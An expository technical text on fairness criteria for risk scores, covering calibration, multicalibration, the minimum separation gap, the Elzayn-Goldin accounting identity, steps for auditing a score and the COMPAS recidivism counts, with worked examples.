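Excess risk is an average over the whole population, so a small group can have large errors without raising it much. With an excess risk of 0.0004, the average calibration gap is at most 0.02. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the gap can be as large as √(0.0004/0.01) = 0.2. All of the excess risk could come from that group, whose scores would then be off by 20 percentage points.

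Theorem 2.8 shows that this weakness is not an artefact of the proof. Liu and colleagues construct a population in which the pattern in a small group is unrelated to the pattern in the rest, so data on the majority give no information about the minority. If the small group is a share p of n training records, its gap can be of order 1/√(pn), where pn is the number of training records from the group, while the excess risk for the whole population is only of order 1/n. Real groups usually have something in common, so a model may do better than this, but you can't tell from the overall loss whether it has.

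### Why the square root cannot be improved

Because the bound on the calibration gap scales with the square root of the excess risk, cutting the excess risk to a quarter only halves the bound. Theorem 2.7 shows that this square-root dependence can't be improved in general, even when the model class contains the best possible score and the features determine the group.

In the construction behind the theorem, each person's features are a position on a circle. Risk peaks at 75% at one point and falls smoothly to 25% at the opposite point. The modeller knows this pattern but has to estimate the peak's position from data on n people, and the estimate is typically off by an angle of order 1/√n.

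A line from the estimated peak through the centre of the circle divides people into two groups. Two people at the same distance from the estimated peak, one in each group, get the same score. But the true peak lies slightly to one side of the line, so the person on that side has the higher risk. The score is therefore not sufficient. Its calibration gap is proportional to the error in the angle, while its excess risk is proportional to the square of that error. Here the calibration gap is about 90% of √(excess risk), however large n is.

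In their appendix, Liu and colleagues apply the same formula for the sufficiency gap to almost every dividing line through the centre. The formula is exact only for the line just described. With other lines, some pairs of people with equal scores fall into the same group, which shrinks the gap by a constant factor. The gap still depends on n in the same way, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

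By the theorem, any method that learns a score of this form from n records can have calibration and sufficiency gaps of order 1/√n, while ordinary training has an excess risk of order 1/n. A fairness constraint therefore could not guarantee substantially better calibration here. A separate result shows that a well-trained score must also have large separation and independence gaps when base rates differ.

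### Tests on income and reoffending data

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets. The Adult dataset has 14 demographic features for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The Broward dataset covers 7,214 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, with seven features for predicting reoffending within two years. They fitted a logistic regression to 80% of each dataset and checked the scores on the rest.

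They divided the scores on Adult into ten equal intervals and compared the groups' outcome rates in each. With all features, the scores were close to calibrated by gender and by race. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every score interval. The remaining features evidently contained most of the group information that mattered. Results were similar for groups defined by age, education, type of employer, working hours, and race and gender combined, with the confidence intervals overlapping in most or all score intervals.

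Overlapping confidence intervals are a lenient standard, particularly for small groups, whose intervals are wide. The experiments in which Liu and colleagues varied the number of people in the training data and the complexity of the model are more informative. The excess risk is unknown, but both changes should affect it. They simplified the model by dropping features or penalising large coefficients more heavily.

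On the Adult dataset, the sufficiency gap shrank as the training set grew, and the sufficiency gap by race approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. Simpler models had both a higher loss and a larger sufficiency gap. As the theory predicts, better prediction brought the score closer to sufficiency but did not remove the differences between people with the same outcome.

The Broward results are noisier. By race, the sufficiency gap again fell with more data, while the separation gap settled at about 0.05. By gender, the sufficiency gap stayed at about 0.03 throughout. Much of that 0.03 may be sampling error, because the estimate averages absolute differences, so chance differences don't cancel out. The researchers divided the test set of about 1,440 people into eight score ranges. If one group makes up a fifth of each range, even a perfectly sufficient score would show an estimated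 gap of about 0.02 by chance.

Liu and colleagues argue that the findings also limit what calibration can show about fairness. If ordinary training produces calibration by default, a developer who reports a calibrated score may have done nothing beyond ordinary training. The researchers conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only where people would be comfortable with unconstrained machine learning anyway.

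### Calibration for many overlapping groups

Most people belong to several groups, and a score can be calibrated by race and by sex but not for black women. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group on a long list, including groups that overlap.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to choose patients for follow-up visits. The score may be calibrated overall but not for older patients or for patients of one clinic. If the groups didn't overlap, the hospital could correct the scores with a separate conversion table for each group. But suppose that, among patients who score 0.3, 40% of the older ones and 20% of the clinic's patients have the outcome. For an older patient of that clinic who scores 0.3, one table would give 0.4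 and the other 0.2.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm instead corrects one calibration failure at a time. It looks for a group and a score value at which the outcome rate differs from the score, shifts the scores of those people, and then searches again, since correcting one group's scores can make another group's less calibrated. Each correction lowers the average squared loss. If people in a group who score 0.3 make up 10% of the population, and 40% of them have the outcome, raising their scores to 0.4 lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. The loss can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of corrections this large before it stops.

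Correcting a calibration failure in an identifiable group reduces the loss. If the model class includes the corrected model, and training finds the model with the lowest loss, the failure cannot remain. Miscalibration may persist when the class is too limited to include the corrected model, as with the logistic regression that gave 0.22 to people with a 10% risk.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) develop this idea into a theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. Liu and colleagues' result guarantees a small gap only if the model is already close to the best possible score, a condition that Błasiok and colleagues consider too much to expect in practice. Their theorem doesn't require this condition. It applies to models that are neural networks with n nodes, and it covers every group that a network with k nodes can identify. For any tolerance α,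 a network with the lowest loss for its size has a multicalibration error of at most √α, except at no more than (k + 2)/α "unlucky" values of n.

The proof works because adding a correction to a network gives a slightly larger network. If a network with n nodes has a multicalibration error above √α, some network with k + 2 more nodes has a loss that is lower by more than α. The lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1 and never rises as networks grow, so drops of that size can occur at only a limited number of values of n.

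The guarantee is weak for small groups, because the error counts each group in proportion to its size. With k = 10 and α = 0.01, at most 1,200 network sizes are unlucky, and the error at every other size is at most 0.1. Scores for a group that makes up 10% of the population could be off by 1, the largest possible amount, without exceeding that limit. To keep such a group's average score within 0.1 of its outcome rate, the error must be at most 0.01. That requires α = 0.0001, which allows up to 120,000 unlucky sizes. The theorem also assumes that training finds a network with nearly the lowest possible loss in the population, and it doesn't show that the usual training algorithms do so. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

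### When correction helped in experiments

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. The paper compares the corrected scores with those from ordinary training by the largest calibration error in any group.

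On tabular data, which includes most credit, medical and criminal-justice records, correction after ordinary training usually brought little or no improvement to simple neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. Support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes, whose raw scores are often poorly calibrated, almost always improved by 0.05 or more. Isotonic regression, an older method that fits one rising curve from scores to outcome rates for the whole population, often did nearly as well.

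The results for MEPS, a dataset of about 11,000 people used for predicting medical visits, show what these comparisons can hide:

| Model | Worst-group error, ordinary training | After isotonic regression | After Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

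Logistic regression did best without any correction, but its scores for the worst group were still off by about eight percentage points, some of which may be noise because the group is small. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm ended with the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, whichever model it started from. Only about 17% of people in this dataset have the outcome, so predicting "no" for everyone would be about 83% accurate. The algorithm may therefore have achieved its calibration largely by no longer distinguishing between people.

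Correction was more useful for image and language models. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classifies tissue images. For a model that detects toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

Correction also uses up data, because a developer normally has to set aside records that the original model has not seen. On the mortgage data, a neural network had the lowest worst-group error when Hansen and colleagues set aside 40% of the training records, but doing so lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points.

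Later studies found larger benefits, mostly with methods that correct a score with another round of ordinary training. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, add a set of small decision trees to an existing score. Each tree can split people once by score and once by group, so it can correct one group within one range of scores. They prove that the result is nearly multicalibrated if repeating the step would barely reduce the loss further, a condition that held on all their datasets. They also report that ordinary training alone often fell short, but their starting models for tabular data were linear, so the models' simplicity may explain part of the shortfall.

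*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The developer names the features to protect but does not have to list the groups. The method trains decision trees on the features and the current score, updates the score, and repeats this until the loss on separate validation data stops falling. Starting from logistic regression on 11 public datasets, it reduced multicalibration error over a very large set of groups by 56% on average, compared with 12% for Jin and colleagues' method, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, Jin and colleagues' method did nearly as well as MCGrad, with a reduction of 51% compared with 54%.

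These figures conflict with Hansen and colleagues' less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues divide the miscalibration in each group by its sampling error, so on very large datasets even a small gap can count as a large error. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on a dataset of 3.2 million people but by only 2.8% on MEPS. It also predicted better than the logistic regression it started from, reducing log loss by about 10% on average. Some of the gain in calibration therefore probably came from learning patterns that logistic regression could not represent, which is how a better model should help under Liu and colleagues' theorem.

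In Meta's own tests, MCGrad did better than Platt scaling, a standard overall recalibration method, for 24 of 27 models in live use. The original models were already flexible tree ensembles, so the benefit isn't limited to simple models. But the published results from live use concern overall accuracy and calibration, and don't show how much the scores improved for particular groups.

Calibration also depends on the quality of the outcome data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that models trained on weak labels, which reveal the outcome only indirectly or in part, start out less well calibrated and that correction is especially useful for them.

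### How much data multicalibration needs

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, ask whether correction is worth the training data a developer gives up for it. They provide the first general theory for methods like MCGrad that use the current score as a feature. If the trees or other models can adjust one group's scores within a chosen range without changing any other scores, the final score is multicalibrated once the developer rounds it to a limited number of values. Older algorithms round at every step, which makes them sensitive to how finely they divide the scores. Rounding only at the end does not necessarily reduce the amount of data needed, because more flexible models need more data.

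In general, keeping multicalibration error within ε takes a number of records that grows as 1/ε³. The best known methods achieve this rate, and no method can do better. Liu and colleagues' results imply growth of only 1/ε² for one fixed set of groups and a simple model class that contains the best possible score. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about a million records in the general case and 10,000 in the simpler one.

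Until recently, the methods that reached the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised scores, so the same patient could get a different score each time. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removed the randomness without increasing the rate. Okoroafor then achieved the same dependence on ε without checking every group. An analyst can check every group on a short list, but this is impossible when the list includes, for example, every group that a small decision tree can describe. For some collections of groups this large, measuring the multicalibration error of an existing score is computationally harder than learning a new score with a small error.

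## How large the gaps of a calibrated score must be

The impossibility theorems show that an imperfect calibrated score must have a separation gap when base rates differ, but they give little information about its size. Liu and colleagues show that the gap is at least the spread of the groups' base rates multiplied by the share of the variation in outcomes that the score leaves unexplained. In the worked example, this minimum and the score's actual gap are both 0.075, so no calibrated score that predicts equally well could have a smaller gap.

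### Measuring the gaps

Liu and colleagues define both gaps as average distances between average scores:

- separation gap = E|E[S | Y, A] − E[S | Y]|
- independence gap = E|E[S | A] − E[S]|

To find the separation gap, take the average score of the people who share a person's outcome and group, measure how far it is from the average score of everyone with that outcome, and average this distance over all people. In the worked example:

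| | People | Their average score | Average of everyone with that outcome | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the outcome | 500 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Group B, with the outcome | 300 | 0.433 | 0.55 | 0.117 |
| Group A, without it | 500 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Group B, without it | 700 | 0.243 | 0.30 | 0.057 |

Weighting each distance by the number of people gives 0.075. The independence gap is calculated without outcomes. Scores average 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.4 overall, so each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, and the gap is 0.1.

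Both measures compare only averages, so a separation gap of zero means balance for the positive and negative class, and an independence gap of zero means equal average scores across groups. A score with a gap above zero fails the full test, but a score with a gap of zero can still fail it.

### The minimum separation gap

Proposition 2.5 concerns the best possible score:

separation gap ≥ C × Q

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. C is the share of the outcome's variance that remains once the features and the group are known. In the example, Q is 0.1. The remaining variance is 0.18, the squared loss of the best possible score, and the total variance is 0.24, the squared loss from giving everyone the overall base rate of 0.4. C is therefore 0.18/0.24 = 0.75, and the minimum gap is C × Q = 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.

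The derivation is short and uses the bookkeeping equation from the impossibility proofs. As before, x is the average score of a group's members without the outcome, y is the average score of those with it, and q is the group's base rate. A bar marks the same quantity for the whole population, so in the example x̄ = 0.30, ȳ = 0.55 and q̄ = 0.4.

1. Suppose everyone got the average score of all people with their outcome, x̄ or ȳ. A group's average score would then be x̄ + q(ȳ − x̄), which is 0.425 in A and 0.375 in B.
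2. Calibration requires averages of 0.5 and 0.3. A's average must be 0.075 higher than in step 1, and B's must be 0.075 lower. For any group the difference is (q − q̄) × (1 − (ȳ − x̄)), because the population as a whole satisfies q̄ = x̄ + q̄(ȳ − x̄).
3. This difference can only come from group members whose average score departs from that of others with the same outcome. It equals q(y − ȳ) + (1 − q)(x − x̄). The group's contribution to the separation gap is the same sum with each term made positive, so it is at least as large.
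4. Averaging over the groups gives a separation gap of at least Q × (1 − (ȳ − x̄)).
5. For a calibrated score, ȳ − x̄ is the share of the outcome's variance that the score explains. It always equals the covariance of score and outcome divided by the variance of the outcome, and calibration makes that covariance equal to the variance of the score. In the example this is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25, which leaves C = 0.75.

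With a calibrated score, the average scores of A and B must differ by as much as their base rates. Part of that difference arises because A has more people with the outcome, and people with the outcome score higher on average. The rest has to come from A's members scoring higher on average than B's members with the same outcome. This second part is larger when the score is worse at distinguishing people with the outcome from people without it.

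Step 3 holds with equality if A's members score higher than B's in both outcome classes, as they do here. The separation gap exceeds the minimum only when a group scores higher in one class and lower in the other, which happens when one group's outcomes are much easier to predict than the other's. If the features leave a share C_a of the outcome's variance in group a unexplained, then x = qC_a and y = 1 − (1 − q)C_a. Here C_a is 0.76 in A and 0.81 in B. With these base rates, the separation gap equals the minimum as long as A's share is between 0.6 and 1.4 times B's.

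Outside that range the difference can be large. In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 50% and unequally informative features, Q is zero, so the minimum is zero. But if the groups are the same size, the separation gap is 0.1.

### What the bound adds to the two earlier results

Liu and colleagues state the proposition for the best possible score, but the proof uses only that score's calibration within groups. The same minimum therefore holds for any calibrated score, with C replaced by the score's own mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. For instance, a score that gives everyone their group's base rate has a mean squared error of 0.23 and a separation gap of 0.1 × 0.23/0.24, or about 0.096.

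The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows directly. If a calibrated score is balanced for both classes, its separation gap is zero, so either Q is zero, which means base rates are equal, or the mean squared error is zero, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem for approximate conditions relates the violations to these two cases only through a loose function of the tolerance. Liu and colleagues' bound is in the units of the score, covers any number of groups, and changes smoothly as base rates converge or prediction improves.

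Chouldechova's identity is exact, but it applies to decisions at one threshold. It connects to the result of Kleinberg and colleagues when a score takes only two values. They note that their model covers yes-or-no decisions if each decision's score is the outcome rate among the people who receive it. Within an outcome class, the difference between the groups' average scores then equals the difference in the share flagged multiplied by the distance between the two score values. In the worked example, the scores are 0.5 apart and the false positive rates differ by 27.4 percentage points, so average scores among people without the outcome differ by 0.137.

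| | Compares | Requires | Gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Average scores within each outcome | Calibration within groups | The exceptions in which no gap is necessary |
| Chouldechova | Error rates at one threshold | Equal positive predictive values | The exact relation between the error rates |
| Liu and colleagues | Average scores within each outcome | Calibration within groups, or low excess risk | A minimum size for the average gap |

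In the Broward County records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of 3,696 black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of 2,454 white defendants. This makes Q about 0.058. A calibrated score that explained 13% of the variance in reoffending would therefore have a separation gap of at least 0.05. The gap by race also settled at 0.05 when Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the same county. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that a gap of this size can arise without any fault in the model. The minimum gap would fall to 0.025 only if the score explained more than half of the variance.

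### Scores that are only close to the best possible

A trained model is never exactly calibrated, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to any score with low excess risk. Corollary 2.6 and Proposition F.1 give

- separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2 × √(excess risk / κ)
- independence gap ≥ Q − 2 × √(excess risk / κ)

where κ depends on the loss, as in the limit on the calibration gap, and is 1 for squared loss. The starting point is that the best possible score S* has a separation gap of at least C × Q and an independence gap of exactly Q. Replacing S* with the model's score S moves each average in the definitions. The averages within groups move by at most E|S − S*| on average, and so do the averages they are compared with, so each gap can shrink by at most twice that amount. The proof for the calibration gap already showed that E|S − S*| is at most √(excess risk / κ).

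The corollary is informative only for models very close to optimal. In the worked example, the minimum separation gap falls to zero once excess risk passes 0.0014. The best possible score has a loss of 0.18, so a model's loss must be within 1% of that for the corollary to imply a separation gap. For the independence gap, the limit on excess risk is 0.0025.

Much of this looseness comes from the factor of 2, which a slightly different argument removes. The shrinkage depends on how far the average of S − S* among people with the same outcome and group is from its average among everyone with that outcome. Neither averaging a quantity within sets of people nor subtracting its mean can increase its mean square, so the shrinkage is at most √(excess risk / κ). The lower bound on the separation gap then stays positive until excess risk reaches 0.0056. A direct calculation shows that the true limit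 is about 0.0068, below which every score in the example has a positive separation gap.

For the independence gap, the sharper version gives a limit of 0.01. This limit is exact, because subtracting 0.1 from every score in A and adding 0.1 to every score in B closes the gap and reaches that limit.

### An identity that includes miscalibration

These bounds start from a calibrated score or one close to the best possible. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, allow a score to be badly calibrated in each of two groups, as long as it is calibrated overall: among all people who score s, a share s has the outcome. They measure two kinds of difference between the groups:

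- Weighted miscalibration starts from the difference between A's and B's outcome rates at each score.
- Weighted imbalance starts from the difference between A's and B's average scores within each outcome class.

Each difference gets a weight, and the weighted differences are added up. The weight is the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by A's share of those people and by B's share of them. A difference therefore counts for most where many people are and both groups are well represented. For any score that is calibrated overall,

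weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)).

The last factor is A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

In the worked example, group A contains 500 of the 800 people with the outcome (62.5%) and 500 of the 1,200 without it (41.7%). These shares differ by 0.208, so the budget is 0.18 × 0.208 = 0.0375. Miscalibration is zero, so imbalance must account for the whole budget. Among people with the outcome, the groups' average scores differ by 0.187. Multiplying this by its weight, 0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.094, gives 0.0175. Among people without the outcome, the difference is 0.137 and the weight is 0.146, which gives the remaining 0.02.

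The proof follows the covariance between group and outcome. Let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B.

1. Split the covariance of G and Y into a part within score values and a part between them. The part within score values is the weighted miscalibration. Because the score is calibrated overall, the part between them is the covariance of G and S.
2. Split the covariance of G and S in the same way, but by outcome. The part within outcomes is the weighted imbalance. The part between outcomes is (ȳ − x̄) times the covariance of G and Y.
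3. Putting the two together, miscalibration plus imbalance equals the covariance of G and Y multiplied by 1 − (ȳ − x̄). That factor is again the unexplained share of the outcome's variance, and rearranging gives the identity.

In the example, the covariance of G and Y is 0.05. The difference between outcomes accounts for a quarter of this, or 0.0125, and the remaining 0.0375 is imbalance.

For two groups and a score calibrated in each, Liu and colleagues' minimum is always twice the budget. When the groups make up shares a and 1 − a of an outcome class, the average distance from the class average is 2a(1 − a) times the difference between the groups, while that difference has a weight of a(1 − a) in the identity. A budget of 0.0375 therefore gives a minimum of 0.075.

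Calling the budget "total" is misleading because it is a net amount. Differences favouring one group cancel differences favouring the other, as Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge. In the earlier case of equal base rates and unequal predictability, the budget is zero, although the groups' average scores differ by 0.2 within each outcome class.

Miscalibration can cancel in the same way. Its weighted sum depends only on how far the difference between the groups' average scores falls short of the difference in base rates (step 1 of the proof). A score that understated A's risk at high values and overstated it at low values could make this sum zero, so an analyst can't use the sum in place of a check at each score.

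The identity also holds for any yes-or-no decision, because we can score each person by the overall outcome rate among people who received the same decision, and that score is calibrated overall. One example is the lottery that flagged 333 people in A so that positive predictive values and true positive rates matched those in B. Because the lottery discards information, the mean squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.207 and the budget from 0.0375 to 0.043. Of that 0.043, 0.036 comes from the unflagged people, of whom 40% have the outcome in A and 20% in B. The other 0.007 comes from the unequal false positive rates.

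### The identity on COMPAS data

Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on the COMPAS records, comparing black and white defendants, and on three standard datasets about income, credit and bank marketing. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, starting with one feature and adding more, but never group membership. They then recalibrated every model overall with isotonic regression and estimated miscalibration in 20 score ranges.

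On all four datasets, the sum of miscalibration and imbalance stayed close to the predicted line. As the models gained features, their mean squared error fell and the sum shrank towards zero. The split between miscalibration and imbalance also shifted, and some components changed sign. A developer who adds useful features can therefore expect the sum to fall, but some components may not.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the identity is algebra and no dataset can contradict it. The experiment could only test whether imperfect recalibration and grouping scores into ranges cause large errors in practice, and here they did not. Elzayn and Goldin also tested methods that modify a model to make it fairer, which mostly narrowed one kind of gap while widening another.

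### Why better prediction shrinks one gap and not the other

The independence gap of a calibrated score is always Q, because the average score in each group must equal its base rate. Better prediction cannot change that. The minimum separation gap is Q multiplied by the unexplained share of the variance, so it falls as prediction improves and disappears when prediction is perfect. Four scores for the people in the worked example show the difference:

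| Score | Mean squared error | Weighted miscalibration | Weighted imbalance | Separation gap | Independence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The group's base rate | 0.23 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 or 0.2, depending on the features | 0.18 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The two papers seem to disagree about what better prediction does. Liu and colleagues conclude that a score violates separation more strongly as its excess risk falls, while Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together. The table supports both conclusions. Replacing a score of 0.4 for everyone with the best possible score reduces the budget from 0.05 to 0.0375, but it raises the separation gap from zero to 0.075 because miscalibration becomes imbalance.

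However, Liu and colleagues state their result more strongly than their proof supports. Their lower bound on the separation gap rises as excess risk falls, but the gap itself may shrink. For example, the base-rate score has an excess risk of 0.05 and a larger separation gap than the best possible score.

Excess risk and mean squared error also respond to different improvements. More training records bring a model closer to the best possible score for its features but leave C unchanged, which is why the separation gap in Liu and colleagues' experiments didn't disappear as the training set grew. Lowering C requires features that carry new information about the outcome.

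### Outcomes that are not yes-or-no

The conflict between calibration and balance can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income. Calibration then means people with score s have an average outcome of s, and balance means people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups. Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score that has both properties, even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

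In their example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The only feature records whether a person's outcome is above 0.5, and the score is 0.75 for those above and 0.25 for those below. One group, here called C, makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and group D is everyone else. Group membership is random within each half. The average outcome is therefore 0.7 in C and 0.3 in D.

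The score is calibrated in both groups, because people in the lower half have an average outcome of 0.25 and people in the upper half have an average of 0.75, whichever group they belong to. It is balanced because two people with the same outcome always get the same score. But it is far from a perfect predictor, since someone with an outcome of 0.51 gets the same score as someone with an outcome of 1.

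For outcomes of any kind, the budget is a covariance, taken over outcome levels:

Cov(group's share of people with outcome Y, Y − average score of people with outcome Y).

In the example, C's share is constant within each half, and the errors in each half average zero, so the covariance is zero. The errors cannot cancel this way when the outcome is yes-or-no, because an imperfect calibrated score is too low on average for people with the outcome and too high for people without it. When base rates differ, one group is over-represented among the people whose scores are too low.

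Because of this looser link, greater accuracy no longer always shrinks the budget. If a developer makes the scores of people with the same outcome less scattered without changing their average, the mean squared error falls but the budget stays the same. An improvement can even increase the budget if it reduces average errors mainly at outcome levels where they had been offsetting errors at other levels. Accuracy still limits the budget, which can't exceed the root mean squared error times the standard deviation of the group's share across outcomes.

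Elzayn and Goldin give general conditions under which such a score exists. The features it uses must leave some of the outcome unexplained, and the group's share must vary with those features. Group membership must also add no information about the outcome once the features are known, and none about the features once the outcome is known. Together, these last two conditions are very restrictive, because they require the group's share among people with given features to equal its share among people with a given outcome, for every combination of features and outcome that occurs. If the outcome had only two values and the group's share differed between them, the features would determine the outcome, and the score would be perfect.

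The example also depends on combinations that never occur, since nobody with an outcome above 0.5 scores 0.25. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) states the general rule that a score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if the score and the outcome are jointly unrelated to the group, or if some combination of values has probability zero, as in this example.

The conflict returns under two further conditions. First, the group's share must never change direction as the outcome rises. Second, the average score must not change faster than the outcome, so that people whose outcomes differ by 0.1 have average scores at most 0.1 apart. The prediction error, Y minus the average score at Y, then never falls as the outcome rises. Calibration and balance require this error and the group's share to have a covariance of zero. Because each moves in only one direction, this is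 possible only if one of them is constant, so either the score is perfect or the group is unrelated to the outcome. A yes-or-no outcome always meets both conditions, because it has only two levels and scores cannot differ by more than 1.

The example breaks the second condition because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at an outcome of 0.5. Elzayn and Goldin note that whether a real model meets that condition depends on modelling choices, such as how strongly training penalises large coefficients.

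Even with the jump, a modest change to the example brings the conflict back. Suppose C's share rises steadily with the outcome, from 0% at 0 to 100% at 1, instead of in one step. The score is still balanced but no longer calibrated in each group. People who score 0.25 now have an average outcome of 0.33 in C and 0.22 in D. The score can be both balanced and calibrated only if the groups are indistinguishable within each half, and real groups that differ in income or health seldom are.

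Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend the proofs of conflict to outcomes with several categories, such as credit tiers or triage levels. Only a useless score can satisfy both separation and demographic parity when the outcome is yes-or-no, but they find that with several categories the two can coexist under very specific conditions.

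For example, suppose need is low, medium or high for 25%, 50% and 25% of one group, and for 40%, 20% and 40% of the other. A rule that selects everyone with high need, half of those with medium need and nobody with low need selects 50% of each group. The rule treats people with the same need alike, and its selections are informative about need. The selection rates match only because the second group's shares with low and high need are each 15 percentage points larger than the first group's. If the second group had more people with high need and fewer with low need, the same rule would select a larger share of them.

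## Auditing a score: forced gaps and faults in the model

When a score's error rates differ between groups, an auditor has to work out how much of the gap base rates would force on any calibrated score of the same accuracy, and how much comes from a fault in the model. For COMPAS, base rates and limited accuracy account for the whole gap between black and white defendants. A score with that result can still be faulty, because the gap that base rates force is larger for less accurate scores, and a developer can make a score less accurate for one group while keeping it calibrated.

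### The audit in order

1. Estimate each group's base rate, with an interval, and find out how people came to be in the data.
2. Test calibration in each group. Sort the group's members into score ranges and compare the outcome rate in each range with the average score of the same people, again with intervals.
3. Measure the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use, and the average scores of people with and without the outcome.
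4. Compute the forced gap, C × Q, from the base rates and the score's mean squared error. The formula assumes calibration, so a score that failed step 2 first needs a separate conversion table for each group.
5. Look for what remains. This may be miscalibration, a separation gap above the minimum, or a group in which the score explains much less of the outcome than it does elsewhere.

Most complaints concern the third step, but its results are hard to interpret without the first two.

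### How bins and small groups distort the estimates

Few people share exactly the same score, so auditors sort scores into ranges, or bins. Wide bins can make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. Suppose a bin runs from 0.5 to 0.7, and group A's members in it average 0.65 while group B's average 0.55. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated, the groups' outcome rates in this bin will differ by ten percentage points. Step 2 therefore compares each group's outcome rate with its own average score, not with the other group's outcome rate.

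Wide bins can also hide a fault in the model. If everyone in a bin has a true risk of 0.6, scores of 0.5 and 0.7 are both wrong, but they can average 0.6 and match the bin's outcome rate.

Narrow bins hold few people, so their outcome rates are noisy, which inflates the average absolute difference between predicted and observed rates. With ten bins and outcome rates around 30%, a perfectly calibrated score would show an average error of about 0.01 in a group of 10,000 people and about 0.08 in a group of 200. An auditor who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the score is less well calibrated for the small group.

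Petersen and colleagues confirmed this bias in simulations and proposed a measure that reduces it. The measure subtracts the error expected from chance. It uses the largest number of bins for which the outcome rate still rises from each bin to the next and every bin has at least ten people. To get confidence intervals, they drew 200 random samples with replacement from each group's test records and recalculated the measure on each sample.

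A better measure cannot make up for too little data. Petersen and colleagues tested a model of juvenile reoffending in Catalonia on a fifth of 4,652 records, comparing 41 overlapping groups of at least 100 people. The uncertainty intervals were so wide that the researchers could conclude almost nothing about whether the model was fair. In a group of 100 with an outcome rate of 30%, the 95% interval for that rate alone extends about nine percentage points either way. They therefore recommend publishing each group's interval instead of the result of a significance test, and argue that small groups matter as much in the test data as in the training data.

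### The dispute over COMPAS

The counts behind the 2016 story are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept only the people scored before trial, and matched them to later arrests. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, so a flag here means a score of 5 or more.

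| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |
| Reoffended, among those not flagged | 532 of 1,522 (35.0%) | 461 of 1,600 (28.8%) |

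ProPublica's complaint concerned the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who did reoffend were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have a low one.

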